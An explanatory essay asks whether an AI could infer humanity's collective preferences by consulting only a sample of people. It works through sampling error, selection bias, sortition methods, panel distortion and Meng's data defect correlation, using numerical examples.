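# Can an AI learn what humanity wants by consulting only some people?

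## What would it mean to learn humanity's preferences from a sample?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human goals and values. Much of its work concerns a single system that has to work out what its user wants and then do it. The problem is harder when a system's actions affect everyone, because people want different things and nobody has a record of what they all want. One answer is for the AI to talk with people about their values, infer their preferences from those conversations, and use them to guide its actions. It can't yet interview eight billion people, so it would have to act for everyone after talking with only some of them.

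The proposal has four steps. First, the AI talks with a number of participants. Second, it infers each person's preferences from what they say, including preferences on questions that never came up. Third, it combines these by some stated rule into a collective preference, which is a single ranking, choice or score that stands for a whole population. Fourth, it acts on that collective preference towards everyone, including the people it never spoke to. The target population is everyone whose preferences the result should represent, in this case humanity.

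*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes a small working system that learns preferences from a sample, using the example of a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The designers collect people's choices between possible accidents and build a summary model of those choices. When the car faces a new dilemma, it uses the model to infer what all the voters would prefer, then applies a voting rule to choose the outcome that "society" regards as least catastrophic. The paper says that "society" here means society as represented by the voters whose preferences were collected. If those voters were not typical, the chosen outcome may not reflect what other people on the road would prefer.

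Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, stated the ambition far more broadly in a January 2017 talk to AI researchers, which the Future of Life Institute published: "we need a way to figure out what humanity wants". He doubted that asking people would be enough, because what they say they value differs from what they actually value, and their values keep changing. He wanted researchers to design open mechanisms for aggregating global opinion, though he did not propose interviews. The mechanisms would be hard to game and fair to everyone, and might eventually guide a superhuman AI.

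In *Sam Altman has an idea to get AI to 'love humanity'*, Confino (2024) reports a thought experiment by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in which an AI chats with every person for a couple of hours about their value system and then accepts that it can't make everyone happy all the time. Taken literally, this involves no sample, because the AI consults everyone. Altman returned to the idea at the TED conference in April 2025, where he said that OpenAI's AI "can talk to everybody on earth" and learn "the collective value preference" (The Singju Post, *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI Safety*, 2025). In the same answer, though, he said that he was interested in what OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users want. Those users are a self-selected sample and a small minority of humanity.

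Other organisations have moved from thought experiment to practice. The Collective Intelligence Project's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* announced "alignment assemblies", in which ordinary people discuss their hopes and fears about AI and the organisers pass the results to AI developers, starting with OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has since used an AI to interview its own users. This approach is attractive partly because AI might ease the old trade-off between depth and reach. Small groups such as citizens' juries allow informed exchange but reach few people, while referendums and online consultations reach many people but learn little from each (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). An AI interviewer could perhaps interview millions of people in depth. But each person would need a device, a language the system handles well, a couple of free hours and some willingness to discuss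 their values with a machine, so even if everyone in the world were invited, only some would take part.

### A world of two groups

A hypothetical example shows what can go wrong. Group A is 20% of the population, and 70% of its members favour a policy. Group B is the other 80%, and 40% of its members favour it. Every 100 people include 14 supporters from A and 32 from B, so true support is 46% and the policy lacks a majority.

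Now an AI consults people, and 80% of its participants come from A, perhaps because A is where most of the company's customers live. Every participant answers honestly, and the participants from each group are typical of that group. In every 100 participants there are 56 supporters from A and 8 from B:

- the world: 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46
- the consultation: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64

The AI concludes that humanity wants the policy by nearly two to one. It adopts the policy, and most people are against it.

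### Accurate about what?

Calling 46% the "true" figure assumes that somebody has already decided what the AI is measuring. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum argues that society has many aggregate views, and that which one an AI finds depends on decisions about who counts, how to identify each person's views, and how to combine them. He also argues that designers can't "let the AI figure it out", because any procedure for deciding who counts must start with some people already counting. For example, women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

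The definition of "everyone" can change the result before the AI consults anyone. About a quarter of living people are under 15, Baum notes, and elections routinely exclude children on the ground that they lack the capacity for reasoned judgement. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all the under-15s in the two-group world belong to B, and that B's adults hold the same views as B as a whole. Excluding the children leaves 75 of every 100 people, 36 of whom favour the policy, so support rises from 46% to 48%.

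People not yet born are a harder case, since no interviewer can reach them and someone living would have to answer as their proxy. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, grants that living people's concern for future people can give them some weight, but expects that concern to fade for those further off. If future generations count in their own right, even a flawless census of everyone alive today could give a badly skewed picture of what humanity wants. Whether they do count is a moral question that better sampling cannot answer.

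The next decision is which of a person's preferences to record. Baum's example is an environmentalist who drives fast. A car would learn to speed from her driving but to save energy from her answers to a questionnaire, and either preference could be defended as her true view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses relative to present ones, which found annual rates from −6% (the future matters more than the present) to infinity (the future doesn't matter at all). Some of that spread came from what was at stake, such as money or health, but much of it seems to have come from the method of measurement.

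Gabriel gives reasons for caution about learning preferences from behaviour, though Tallinn's worry about what people say might make behaviour look like the more honest source. Many different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour, and behaviour is informative only about choices that people actually face, which leaves out most emergencies. People also adapt to hardship and come to want less, so an AI that learned from their choices could end up treating deprivation as a preference. A designer could aim instead for the preferences people would hold if they were rational and well informed, but then somebody has to choose how to correct what the AI observes. The most ambitious version would have the AI extrapolate what humanity would want if it knew and understood far more. A conversation mainly yields stated preferences, perhaps with some reflection mixed in, so it seems fair to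 judge the interview proposal first by how well it captures those.

Developers must also decide what form the result should take. Suppose an AI asks people how cautious it should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and half say 0 and half say 10. The average is 5, which nobody wants. Reporting only the most popular answer would mean choosing between 0 and 10 at random. Only the full distribution of answers would show that people are split into two camps. In the two-group world, "the policy loses" and "46% are in favour" are both accurate, but neither shows that most of A wants what most of B rejects. Developers don't always make this decision openly. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that alignment methods often combine people's views only implicitly or indirectly, and where that happens it is hard to say what an accurate result would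 be.

The two-group example uses a simple target, the share of all living people who are in favour. Each person counts equally, and their preference is the one they hold today and would state if asked.

### Samples and the errors they bring

With the target fixed, accuracy has a definite meaning. It is the distance between the AI's figure and 46%.

The AI first needs a way to reach people, such as a phone register, a survey panel or the users of a product, which statisticians call the sampling frame. If the frame covers everyone in the target population and a lottery picks participants from it, the result is a random sample, in which each person has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The chances need not be equal. A lottery that gives islanders two tickets each still produces a random sample, because the organisers know about the extra tickets and can allow for them. A convenience sample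 consists of whoever was easy to reach or volunteered, such as people who click on an invitation inside a chatbot. Nobody knows how likely each chatbot user was to take part, and people who have never opened the chatbot had no chance of being included.

Even a perfectly random sample usually differs slightly from its population. If we drew 100 people at random from the two-group world, 43 of them might favour the policy, while in another random 100 it might be 50. This chance difference is called sampling error, and it tends to shrink as the sample grows.

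The gap between 46% and 64% has another source, selection bias, which arises when people's chance of taking part is related to what they would answer. In the example, members of A are sixteen times as likely to take part as members of B, and they are also more likely to say yes. The bias requires both differences. If A and B each had 46% support, the same lopsided consultation would get the right answer. Since the 64% comes from the mix of participants, a consultation ten times the size with the same mix would also arrive at 64%, but would seem much more authoritative.

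Measurement error is the gap between a participant's answer and the preference the question was meant to measure. Someone who privately opposes the policy may tell a friendly chatbot that it sounds reasonable. If one in ten opponents did this, a consultation of the entire world would find 51.4% support instead of 46%, reversing the majority without any selection bias.

People can also cause these errors deliberately. Once they know that a powerful system will act on the result, they have a reason to skew it by recruiting participants who agree with them or campaigning to change what everyone says. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, treats this as a major and neglected weakness of any AI that takes its values from society as a whole. Ordinary opinion polls attract less manipulation because their results usually don't trigger any automatic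 action.

### Accuracy and consent

Suppose the AI avoids all of these errors and arrives at exactly 46%, which means most people oppose the policy. Does that entitle the AI to decide the matter for everyone?

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that someone should rule because they know better than others what should be done. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that if some reasonable citizens could doubt the expert, it is unjustified to expect all of them to accept the expert's rule as legitimate.

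Predicting that someone would agree to something doesn't remove the need for their permission. A bank that correctly predicts a customer would approve a transfer still has to ask. Estlund had human experts in mind, and a defender of the AI could say that it claims to know what people want, which is much closer to consent than a claim to know what is good for them. But the AI would still need people's permission, and it doesn't even predict that the 46% on the losing side would agree.

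A sample of people can have the authority to decide for a whole society, as a trial jury does, without anyone checking its verdict against an opinion poll. A jury's authority comes from an existing law and the procedures around it. An AI that consulted a sample might acquire similar authority if people first authorised the procedure. In his answer at TED, Altman did not specify who would authorise it.

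Some critics would object even then. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues for keeping large language models, the technology behind chatbots, well clear of formal democratic decisions, but welcomes their use in the public debate around those decisions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* contains a related complaint that politics involves organised factions competing for power, which AI leaves out when it summarises people's beliefs to find points of agreement. Better sampling answers neither objection. Both apply mainly to the last step of the proposal, where the AI acts. If the AI's estimate only informed a parliament that already had the authority to decide, the estimate would mainly need to be accurate.

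Consent also requires information that a preference survey may not collect. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) models a society deciding which options to permit. Each voter reports how much they value every option and, separately, which options they find acceptable. An option can fail because too few people accept it, because it disproportionately harms some minority, or because a clearly better one is available. Under the paper's basic rule for protecting minorities, 20% of voters can block an option if they all find it unacceptable and all prefer more than 80% of the options to it. With six options, they can block one that they all find unacceptable and rank last, whatever the other 80% of voters want.

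A lopsided sample would also distort this safeguard, because a group's power to block an option depends on its share of the voters. Group B makes up four-fifths of humanity, so in a vote of the full population its members would have to agree that more than 20% of the options were better than the one they wanted to block. They would have to agree on more than 80% in the consultation, where B supplies only a fifth of the participants.

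## How many people are enough if they are chosen at random?

Suppose an AI had a complete list of humanity, picked names from it at random, and had an honest conversation with everyone it picked. The only error left would be sampling error, and about a thousand conversations would make that small enough for most purposes, almost regardless of how many people were on the list.

### The margin of error

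Count each yes as 1 and each no as 0, and let p be the true share of yes. The variance of one randomly drawn answer, which is its average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p). When the AI averages n independent answers, the chance highs and lows partly cancel, and the variance falls to p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the truth. In large samples the results follow a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. Hence the usual formula:

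margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error is widest when opinion splits evenly. With p = 0.5 and n = 1,000, it is 1.96 × √0.00025 = 0.031, or ±3.1 percentage points. In the two-group world, where 46% favour the policy, about 95 in 100 random consultations of 1,000 people would show support between 43% and 49%. Roughly one in 200 would wrongly show a majority in favour, compared with about one in five if each consultation included only 100 people.

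The formula doesn't include the size of the population, because each draw has a 46% chance of producing a yes whether the list holds a hundred thousand names or eight billion. A lottery doesn't pick the same person twice, so the margin is multiplied by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the population. This reduces the margin from 3.10 points to 3.08 for a city of 100,000, and for the world the change is too small to notice.

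The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. A margin of ±1 point takes about 9,600 people, and ±0.1 point takes about 960,000. The precision an AI needs depends on how evenly people are split. A thousand people are usually enough to tell 46% from a majority, but telling 49.9% from a majority would take about a million.

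### Small groups

The 3.1-point margin applies to humanity as a whole. A random thousand from the two-group world contains about 200 members of A and 800 of B, so the margin is about 6 points for A and 3 for B. A group that makes up 1% of humanity, some 80 million people, supplies about ten participants, for which the formula gives ±31 points. That figure is rough because the bell curve is a poor approximation for so few answers. If all ten say yes, putting 100% into the formula gives a margin of zero, but an exact calculation supports only the conclusion that the group's true support is probably above 69%.

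A random sample can miss smaller groups entirely. A group that makes up 0.1% of humanity has about eight million members. Each draw misses the group with probability 0.999, so the chance that a thousand draws all miss it is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. A sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one member, but one person's answers would reveal little about the views of the whole group. To estimate the group's views to within ±3.1 points, the AI would need to consult a thousand of its members, and a simple lottery would have to draw about a million people to find that many.

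This hardly matters for a question that concerns everyone equally, since a group making up 0.1% of the population can't move the overall result by more than 0.1 percentage points, but it does matter when the decision mainly affects that group. The usual remedy is to give the group's members a higher chance of being selected and then count each of their answers for less in the overall total. This requires somebody to decide beforehand which groups to treat this way and to know who belongs to them.

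### Questions the AI never asked

A 95% margin of error applies to a single question chosen in advance. If the AI asks 100 questions, it should expect about five results to fall outside their margins. The interview proposal requires more, because the AI would also have to act on questions it never asked anyone.

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models that situation. The sample consists of pairs, each made of one issue and one person's yes-or-no judgement on it. A lottery first draws the issue, with more important issues more likely to come up, and then draws someone from the population to judge it. The AI has to use these pairs to choose a complete answer sheet, with a yes or no for every issue, including those that no one in the sample judged. It must choose from a limited set of sheets, which might be the combinations of behaviour that a language model can learn, or the sets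 of building projects that a national budget allows. A sheet's sample score is the share of sampled judgements that it agrees with. Its population score is the share it would agree with if everyone judged every issue, with more important issues counting for more.

The danger is overfitting, which means choosing a sheet that matches the sample by luck. Imagine 1,000 candidate sheets that each agree with exactly half of humanity's judgements. If the AI tests them on ten random judgements, each sheet has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten, so on average about one of them gets a perfect score. An ordinary margin of error doesn't protect against this, because the AI chooses a sheet after seeing the scores. The AI needs a guarantee that covers all the candidates at once.

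Qiu's theorem for yes/no issues supplies one. Let ε be the error the AI can tolerate and δ the risk it accepts of exceeding it. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's sample score lies within ε of its population score, provided that the number of sampled judgements |S| satisfies

|S| ≥ (c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

Here c is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify, so the formula shows how the requirement grows but doesn't give a headcount. V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible the set of candidates is. The AI needs more judgements when this set is more flexible, and roughly four times as many to halve the error. Extra certainty requires few additional judgements, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. The formula doesn't include the number of people in the world or the number of issues.

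The VC dimension is the largest number of issues for which the candidates include every possible pattern of yes and no. Suppose the issues are requests to a chatbot, ranked from harmless to dangerous, and each candidate grants every request below some cut-off and refuses every request above it. For any single request, some candidate grants it and another refuses it. For two requests, no candidate refuses the milder one while granting the more dangerous one, so one of the four patterns is missing and the VC dimension is 1. It stays at 1 even if there are a million kinds of request. If there were instead 20 unrelated issues and the candidates included every combination of answers, the VC dimension would be 20. A modest sample can therefore settle many unasked questions, but only where the answers to some questions limit the possible answers to others.

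The guarantee covers only how accurately the AI can score its candidates, all of which may be poor. Cut-offs, for example, are easy to choose between, but perhaps nobody's views look like a cut-off. Qiu shows that if the AI picks the sheet with the best sample score, that sheet's population score is within 2ε of the best available, because the sample may overrate the chosen sheet by up to ε and underrate the best one by up to ε. In the two-group world, the best available sheet agrees with only 54% of people on the policy. The scores are also averages across issues, so with ε at 0.01, the AI could go against the unanimous wish of humanity on an issue that carries 1% of the total weight without breaching the guarantee.

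Where each issue has several options, Qiu's general bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of issues, unless the designer knows something about how they are connected. (With three or more options there are also impossibility theorems in the style of Kenneth Arrow's, which constrain how any rule can combine the answers, however large the sample.)

The theorem's guarantee requires that the draws be independent and come from the true population. Qiu describes training language models on human preference data as one application, where each comparison an evaluator makes is a sampled judgement. But if the evaluators come from a company's pool of contractors, the theorem at best guarantees accuracy about people in that pool. The draws also aren't independent if one evaluator judges many items.

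### Many answers from one person

A cautious person tends to give cautious answers all the way through, so the fiftieth judgement from someone adds less than the first judgement from a stranger. Suppose 1,000 randomly drawn people give 50 judgements each, and any two judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.2. Each person's total then contains 50 variances, plus 50 × 49 covariances that are each a fifth as large. Compared with independent judgements, the variance of the overall average is larger by a factor of

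1 + (50 − 1) × 0.2 = 10.8

The effective sample size is 50,000 divided by 10.8, or about 4,600, which means a simple random sample of that size would be equally accurate. An AI that treated the 50,000 judgements as independent would claim a margin of error of ±0.4 points when the real margin was ±1.4.

With this correlation, 1,000 people can never be worth more than 1,000/0.2 = 5,000 independent judgements, however long they talk. Ten judgements from each person are already worth about 3,600. If the AI spread the same 50,000 judgements over 5,000 people, with ten from each, they would be worth nearly 18,000. So an AI with a fixed amount of conversation time would estimate the average better by talking more briefly with more people. A two-hour conversation would have to be justified by reducing measurement error, that is, by getting closer to what each person really wants.

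### Does a panel choose what suits everyone?

A percentage also doesn't show how much worse a wrong choice is than the right one. In *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024) study this for panels, small groups that choose on behalf of a population. They place people and options in one space, where a greater distance between a person and an option means that the option suits that person less. An option's social cost is the sum of its distances to everyone in the population. The panel chooses the option with the lowest total distance to its own members. Distortion is the social cost of the panel's choice divided by the social cost of the best option, so 1 means the panel's choice is as good as the best option and 2 means it has twice the social cost.

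One of their examples has three options, with social costs of 101, 39 and 49. Of the 45 possible two-person panels, 17 choose the worst option, for a distortion of 101/39, or about 2.59. Another 18 choose the best option, for a distortion of 1, and the other 10 choose the one in between. A randomly drawn pair therefore has an expected social cost of about 64.6, for a distortion of about 1.66.

Distortion is fairly low in the two-group world, even when the decision is wrong. Suppose each person's dissatisfaction is 0 if they get the outcome they want and 1 if they don't. Total dissatisfaction per hundred people is then 54 if the policy is adopted and 46 if it is rejected, so the wrong decision has a distortion of 1.17. One person picked by lottery to decide for humanity would choose wrongly 46% of the time, and the expected distortion would be only 1.08. These figures are low because opinion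 is nearly even, so either choice disappoints about half of the people. Distortion gets large when a panel's choice is slightly better for its members and far worse for everyone else.

Caragiannis and colleagues construct the worst case for a panel fixed in advance. Every panel member is at distance 3 from option Y and slightly less than 3 from option X, so the panel picks X. Everyone outside the panel is at distance 1 from Y and almost 5 from X. If the panel is a tiny part of the population, the distortion is close to 5.

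A lottery that gives everyone the same chance of a seat does better. Its expected distortion is at most 3 − 2k/n, where k is the number of seats and n is the population. Call the best option Y and the panel's choice X. An outsider's distance to X is at most their distance to Y plus the gap between Y and X, because a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For the same reason, this gap is at most any panel member's distance to Y plus their distance to X. Panel members are on average at least as close to X as to Y, so the gap is at most twice their average distance to Y. Because everyone has an equal chance of a seat, that average matches the whole population's over many lotteries. Outsiders' expected distance to X is therefore at most 1 + 2 = 3 times the population's average distance to Y. The bound for the whole population is slightly lower because it includes the panel members, who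 are closer to X.

By these bounds, a fixed panel would need at least a quarter of the population, which for humanity is two billion people, to match even one person chosen at random. This comparison concerns worst cases. A sensibly chosen fixed panel might do very well on most questions, but nobody could guarantee that it would.

The guarantee is much better when the number of options is limited. With m options, a uniformly random panel of about (12.5/ε²) × ln(144m/ε) people guarantees an expected distortion of at most 1 + ε. For ten options, about 400 people are enough to stay within 50% of the optimum, and about 12,000 to stay within 10%. Staying within 10% for a thousand options takes about 17,700, so a hundred times as many options requires a panel only about half again as large. Again, the panel size doesn't depend on the size of the population. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that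 no selection method can avoid this logarithmic growth, but the constants in that proof are far smaller, so the true requirement may be well below these figures.

Their experiments also support this. Using survey data on 2,498 Austrians and 32,561 Americans, the researchers drew panels of up to 40 people and found that average distortion fell quickly towards 1 as the panels grew. I would not rely on this too heavily, because they had no data on what people wanted from each decision. Instead, they calculated distances from traits such as sex, education and marital status, and used people in the dataset as the options. The experiments therefore show that small panels pick someone demographically central, but we have to assume that this person's views are central too.

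A uniform draw could seat exactly the thousand people on Earth who want an option that everyone else rejects. This is extremely unlikely, but the distortion would be about eight million. An algorithm called Fair Greedy Capture avoids this by grouping people with their nearest neighbours and drawing one member at random from each group. It keeps everyone's chances of selection equal and, for panels of at least three, limits the distortion of every possible panel to 127. That limit is loose, but it doesn't grow with the population. However, the algorithm needs to know where every person stands relative to everyone else.

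Equal chances aren't enough on their own, either, because a good lottery also has to mix people. Suppose there are two camps of equal size, and a coin toss decides which entire camp sits on the panel. Everyone has a 50% chance of a seat and half the population is on the panel, yet the distortion can approach 2.

### Drawing lots without a list of humanity

There is no register of everyone in the world to draw names from, so the 2021 Global Assembly, an online citizens' assembly of 100 people on the climate and ecological crisis, drew locations instead. The Global Assembly's *How we will select the participants* explains that the organisers used a NASA database of population density to draw 100 points on the globe. A community organisation near each point, such as a library or a sports club, would then recruit four to six candidates in the street or by knocking on doors, to avoid favouring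 people with mobile phones or formal addresses. A second lottery would choose one candidate per point, so that the 100 participants together matched the world on gender, age, geography, education and attitude towards climate change.

Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) evaluated the assembly in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*. Curato had chaired one of its advisory committees. China and India each received 18 of the 100 points, almost exactly their shares of the world's population. A draw of this size can't represent small countries in proportion to their populations. Singapore, with 0.07% of the world's people, got one seat, about fourteen times its share, while Haiti, the Bahamas and the Pacific islands, all badly exposed to climate change, got none. Most draws of 100 would miss any particular country of that size.

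On the chosen traits, the match was close:

| | World (target) | Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 49.6% | 50% |
| Under 25 | 20.6% | 20% |
| Never attended school, or left before 12 | 32.5% | 32% |
| Left school at 20 or later | 16% | 21% |
| See climate change as a global crisis | 58.9% | 60% |

But the recruitment behind these figures was often not random. Covid-19 lockdowns ruled out door-knocking in many places, and some hosts were based far from their assigned point. One host in a Latin American city said that approaching strangers in the street was too dangerous. Many hosts turned to people they knew. Curato and colleagues found members who had met their host on a language course or worked with them in a civil society group, although the protocol required at least two degrees of separation. A person's chance of a seat depended on whom they knew. Because that chance is unknown, the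 Global Assembly's members were not a random sample of people by the usual definition, although the places were chosen at random.

The evaluators also found that diverse backgrounds didn't bring equally diverse arguments. Hosts had to find candidates who did not regard climate change as an emergency, and 32% of the members said it was not a global crisis, yet neither climate denial nor deep criticism of capitalism featured in the deliberations. Recruitment through friends and activist networks and the expert material members received may both have contributed, but the evaluation doesn't separate their effects.

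The Global Assembly's *Facilitation Guide of the 2021 Core Assembly* reports that 98 of the 100 members stayed to the end of 68 hours of online sessions. A later assembly on food and climate used the same basic design. Global Assemblies reports that it had 105 members chosen by lottery, each with a local host.

Even with flawless recruitment, 100 people give a margin of about ±10 percentage points, and a group that makes up 1% of humanity is absent from a random hundred about 37% of the time. The organisers hope to draw 1,000 locations in future. Adding locations helps more than adding people at each one, because neighbours' answers tend to resemble each other, as repeated answers from one person do. If ten people came from each of 100 locations and their views had a correlation of 0.1 within each location, the thousand would be only as informative as about 530 independent participants.

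Drawing places first also helps where good lists exist but are kept in local offices. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) develops methods for choosing the municipalities in the first stage and tests them on data from Germany's citizens' assembly on nutrition. French organisers have instead dialled random phone numbers.

### When most people decline

A list solves only part of the problem, because most people on it decline to take part. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) report in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* that, according to organisers of citizens' assemblies, typically only 2–5% of the people contacted are willing to participate. (Sortition is the selection of decision-makers by lot.) More people might agree to talk to an AI, since a chat takes far less time than an assembly, but the share who agree would have to be many times higher before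 refusals stopped mattering.

Even when invitations are sent at random, the people who accept them are self-selected. Suppose organisers in the two-group world send 10,000 letters at random, and 5% of those invited from A accept but only 2% of those from B. The 2,000 letters to A produce 100 volunteers and the 8,000 letters to B produce 160. A now makes up 38% of the pool, nearly twice its share of the population, and support for the policy is about 52% among the volunteers, compared with 46% in the population.

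Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues correct for this by giving each volunteer a chance of selection in inverse proportion to their chance of volunteering. For a panel of 50, each volunteer from A gets a 10% chance of a seat and each from B gets 25%. That fills 10 seats from A and 40 from B, which matches their shares of the population. Everyone who is sent a letter then has the same 0.5% chance of ending up on the panel (5% × 10% for A and 2% × 25% for B). But the organisers don't observe anyone's chance of volunteering. They know who joined the pool but not who would have refused, so the method estimates these chances by comparing the pool with a survey of the general population. It can therefore adjust only for traits that appear in both datasets, and it assumes that everyone has some chance of volunteering.

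Most organisers use quotas instead. For example, they might require that women fill between 19 and 21 of 40 seats, and set similar ranges for traits such as age and education. Quotas nearly always make it impossible to give every volunteer an equal chance, because people from groups that are under-represented among the volunteers need a better chance than the rest. How unequal the chances are depends on the selection algorithm. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) examined LEGACY, a widely used older method that fills seats one at a time while trying not to break a quota later. In nine of the ten real assemblies they studied, LEGACY gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. In the largest, with 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, the average chance was 6.4% and the lowest was at most 0.03%.

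Their replacement, LEXIMIN, builds a collection of panels that meet every quota and assigns each panel a probability. It chooses the probabilities to give the least likely volunteer the best chance of being selected that the quotas permit, then does the same for the next least likely volunteer, and so on, before drawing one panel. In the largest assembly, this raised the lowest chance from at most 0.03% to 2.6%. The Sortition Foundation, a British non-profit, had used LEXIMIN for more than 40 panels by June 2021.

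Much as in the two-camps example, LEXIMIN can equalise individual chances using very few different panels, so certain volunteers may almost always be seated together, or never. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) instead choose evenly among all the panels that satisfy the quotas. This is equivalent to drawing names at random until a panel meets the quotas. Doing that directly would take far too long, but their faster equivalent worked on 78 of 86 real assembly lotteries. When they left one trait, such as age, out of the quotas, their panels were more likely than those of LEXIMIN-type methods to match that trait by chance. This is encouraging because quotas on single traits can't guarantee the right number of young women, for example, let alone balance on opinions that nobody recorded.

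All of these algorithms can still choose only from people who volunteered. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) describes such pools as usually highly self-selected by ideology as well as demographics. At an acceptance rate of 2–5%, at least 95 of every 100 people invited at random are not in the pool when selection starts. Quotas can replace them with volunteers of the same age, sex and education, but those volunteers may not think as they do.

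## How wrong is the answer if some people are likelier to be asked?

Self-selection distorts a result more when taking part is more strongly related to the answer. Beyond a few hundred participants, sample size hardly matters.

### An exact formula for the error

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, the statistician Meng (2018) derived a formula for the error that arises when some people are likelier to be asked than others. An agency had asked him whether to trust a 5% survey sample or administrative records covering 80% of the population.

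Give everyone in the target population two numbers. X is the answer they would give, 1 for yes and 0 for no. R is 1 if they take part and 0 if they don't, so the average of R is f, the share of the population that takes part. Multiplying X by R wipes out the answers of everyone who stayed away. The sample average is therefore the total of R × X divided by the total of R, and dividing both totals by the size of the population gives

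sample average = mean(R × X) / f

Subtracting the population average, mean(X), leaves the error:

error = (mean(R × X) − f × mean(X)) / f

The expression in the outer brackets is the covariance of R and X, which is positive if people who would say yes are likelier to take part. A covariance equals the correlation times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R, which can only be 0 or 1, is √(f(1 − f)). With ρ for the correlation and σ for the standard deviation of the answers, the formula becomes

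error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between whether a person takes part and the answer they would give.

Suppose five people in a village of ten would say yes, and the sample consists of three of them and one person who would say no. The sample shows 75% support, while support in the village is 50%. Here f is 0.4, σ is 0.5 and ρ is about 0.41, so the formula gives an error of 0.41 × √1.5 × 0.5, or about 25 percentage points. The formula holds for any sample in which people answer honestly, because its derivation assumes nothing about how they came to take part.

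In a lottery, ρ differs from zero only by chance. Its typical size is 1/√(N − 1), where N is the population, or about 0.00001 for humanity. Because f is n/N, putting this into the formula cancels N and leaves the ordinary standard error. Without a lottery, nothing makes ρ shrink as the population grows, so N no longer cancels.

The formula also gives an effective sample size. A random sample of m people has a typical error of σ/√m, so a biased sample is about as accurate as a random sample of σ²/error² people. In the two-group world, the lopsided consultation finds 64% support instead of 46%, so its effective sample size is 0.248/0.0324, or about eight people.

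### 2.3 million answers worth 400

Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because it includes only people who took part. An election is one of the few cases where we later learn the right answer. Meng used the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey of Americans that recruits mainly from opt-in panels. He took the 35,829 respondents whom public records confirmed as voters in the 2016 presidential election, and compared their stated preferences with the official result in each state and Washington DC. The correlation for supporting Donald Trump averaged about −0.005, which means that his voters were less likely to be recorded in the data as his voters.

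He then imagined someone pooling all the polls from the last weeks of the campaign, which he guessed might have reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. With opinion evenly split and the same correlation, the error would be

−0.005 × √(0.99/0.01) × 0.5 = −0.025

Support for Trump would appear as 47.5% instead of 50%. An error of 2.5 points is typical of a random sample of 400 people, which has a margin of error of about ±5 points. The usual formula would give the pooled polls a margin of ±0.06 points.

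If some people are likelier to be asked, collecting more answers can narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." A small sample with the same bias is less misleading, because its wider margin of error often includes the true figure.

A correlation of −0.005 is less negligible than it sounds. When 1% of an evenly divided population takes part, the correlation can't exceed about 0.1, even if every participant is a supporter. In the pooled polls, a correlation of −0.005 would mean that Trump's voters were about 10% less likely to take part than everyone else, which makes an error of 2.5 points less surprising.

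### The same error without the correlation

The participation ratio r is how many times as likely supporters are to take part as opponents. If a share p of the population is in favour, then

share in favour among participants = r × p / (r × p + 1 − p)

If opinion is evenly split and supporters are 20% likelier to take part, 120 supporters join for every 100 opponents, so supporters make up 120/220, or 54.5%, of the sample. That is an error of 4.5 points, and it doesn't shrink with more participants or depend on the size of the population. A random sample of 121 people has a standard error of the same size (0.5/√121 = 0.045), so even a very large consultation is only about as accurate as asking 121 random people.

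The correlation, on the other hand, changes with the number of participants, although nobody's behaviour has changed:

| Participants | Share of humanity | Data defect correlation | Margin of error by the usual formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0000125% | 0.00003 | ±3.1 points |
| 1 million | 0.0125% | 0.001 | ±0.1 points |
| 800 million | 10% | 0.03 | ±0.003 points |
| 4 billion | 50% | 0.09 | ±0.002 points |

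The result is about 54.5% in all four consultations. The usual 95% margin would still include the true 50% about 85% of the time with 100 participants, about 18% of the time with 1,000, and practically never with 10,000.

A correlation measured in one survey therefore can't be applied unchanged to another that reaches a different share of the population. Meng's own example seems to have this problem. The 35,829 confirmed voters were about 0.026% of those who voted. At that sampling rate, a correlation of −0.005 in an evenly split electorate corresponds to an error of about 15 points, compared with 2.5 points at 1%. (He left the answers unweighted to see the raw bias, and undecided respondents, who didn't count towards Trump, may account for part of it.) If Trump's voters stay less likely to respond by the same proportion, pooling 2.3 million such answers would leave the error at 15 points,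 making them about as accurate as a random sample of 10 people instead of 400.

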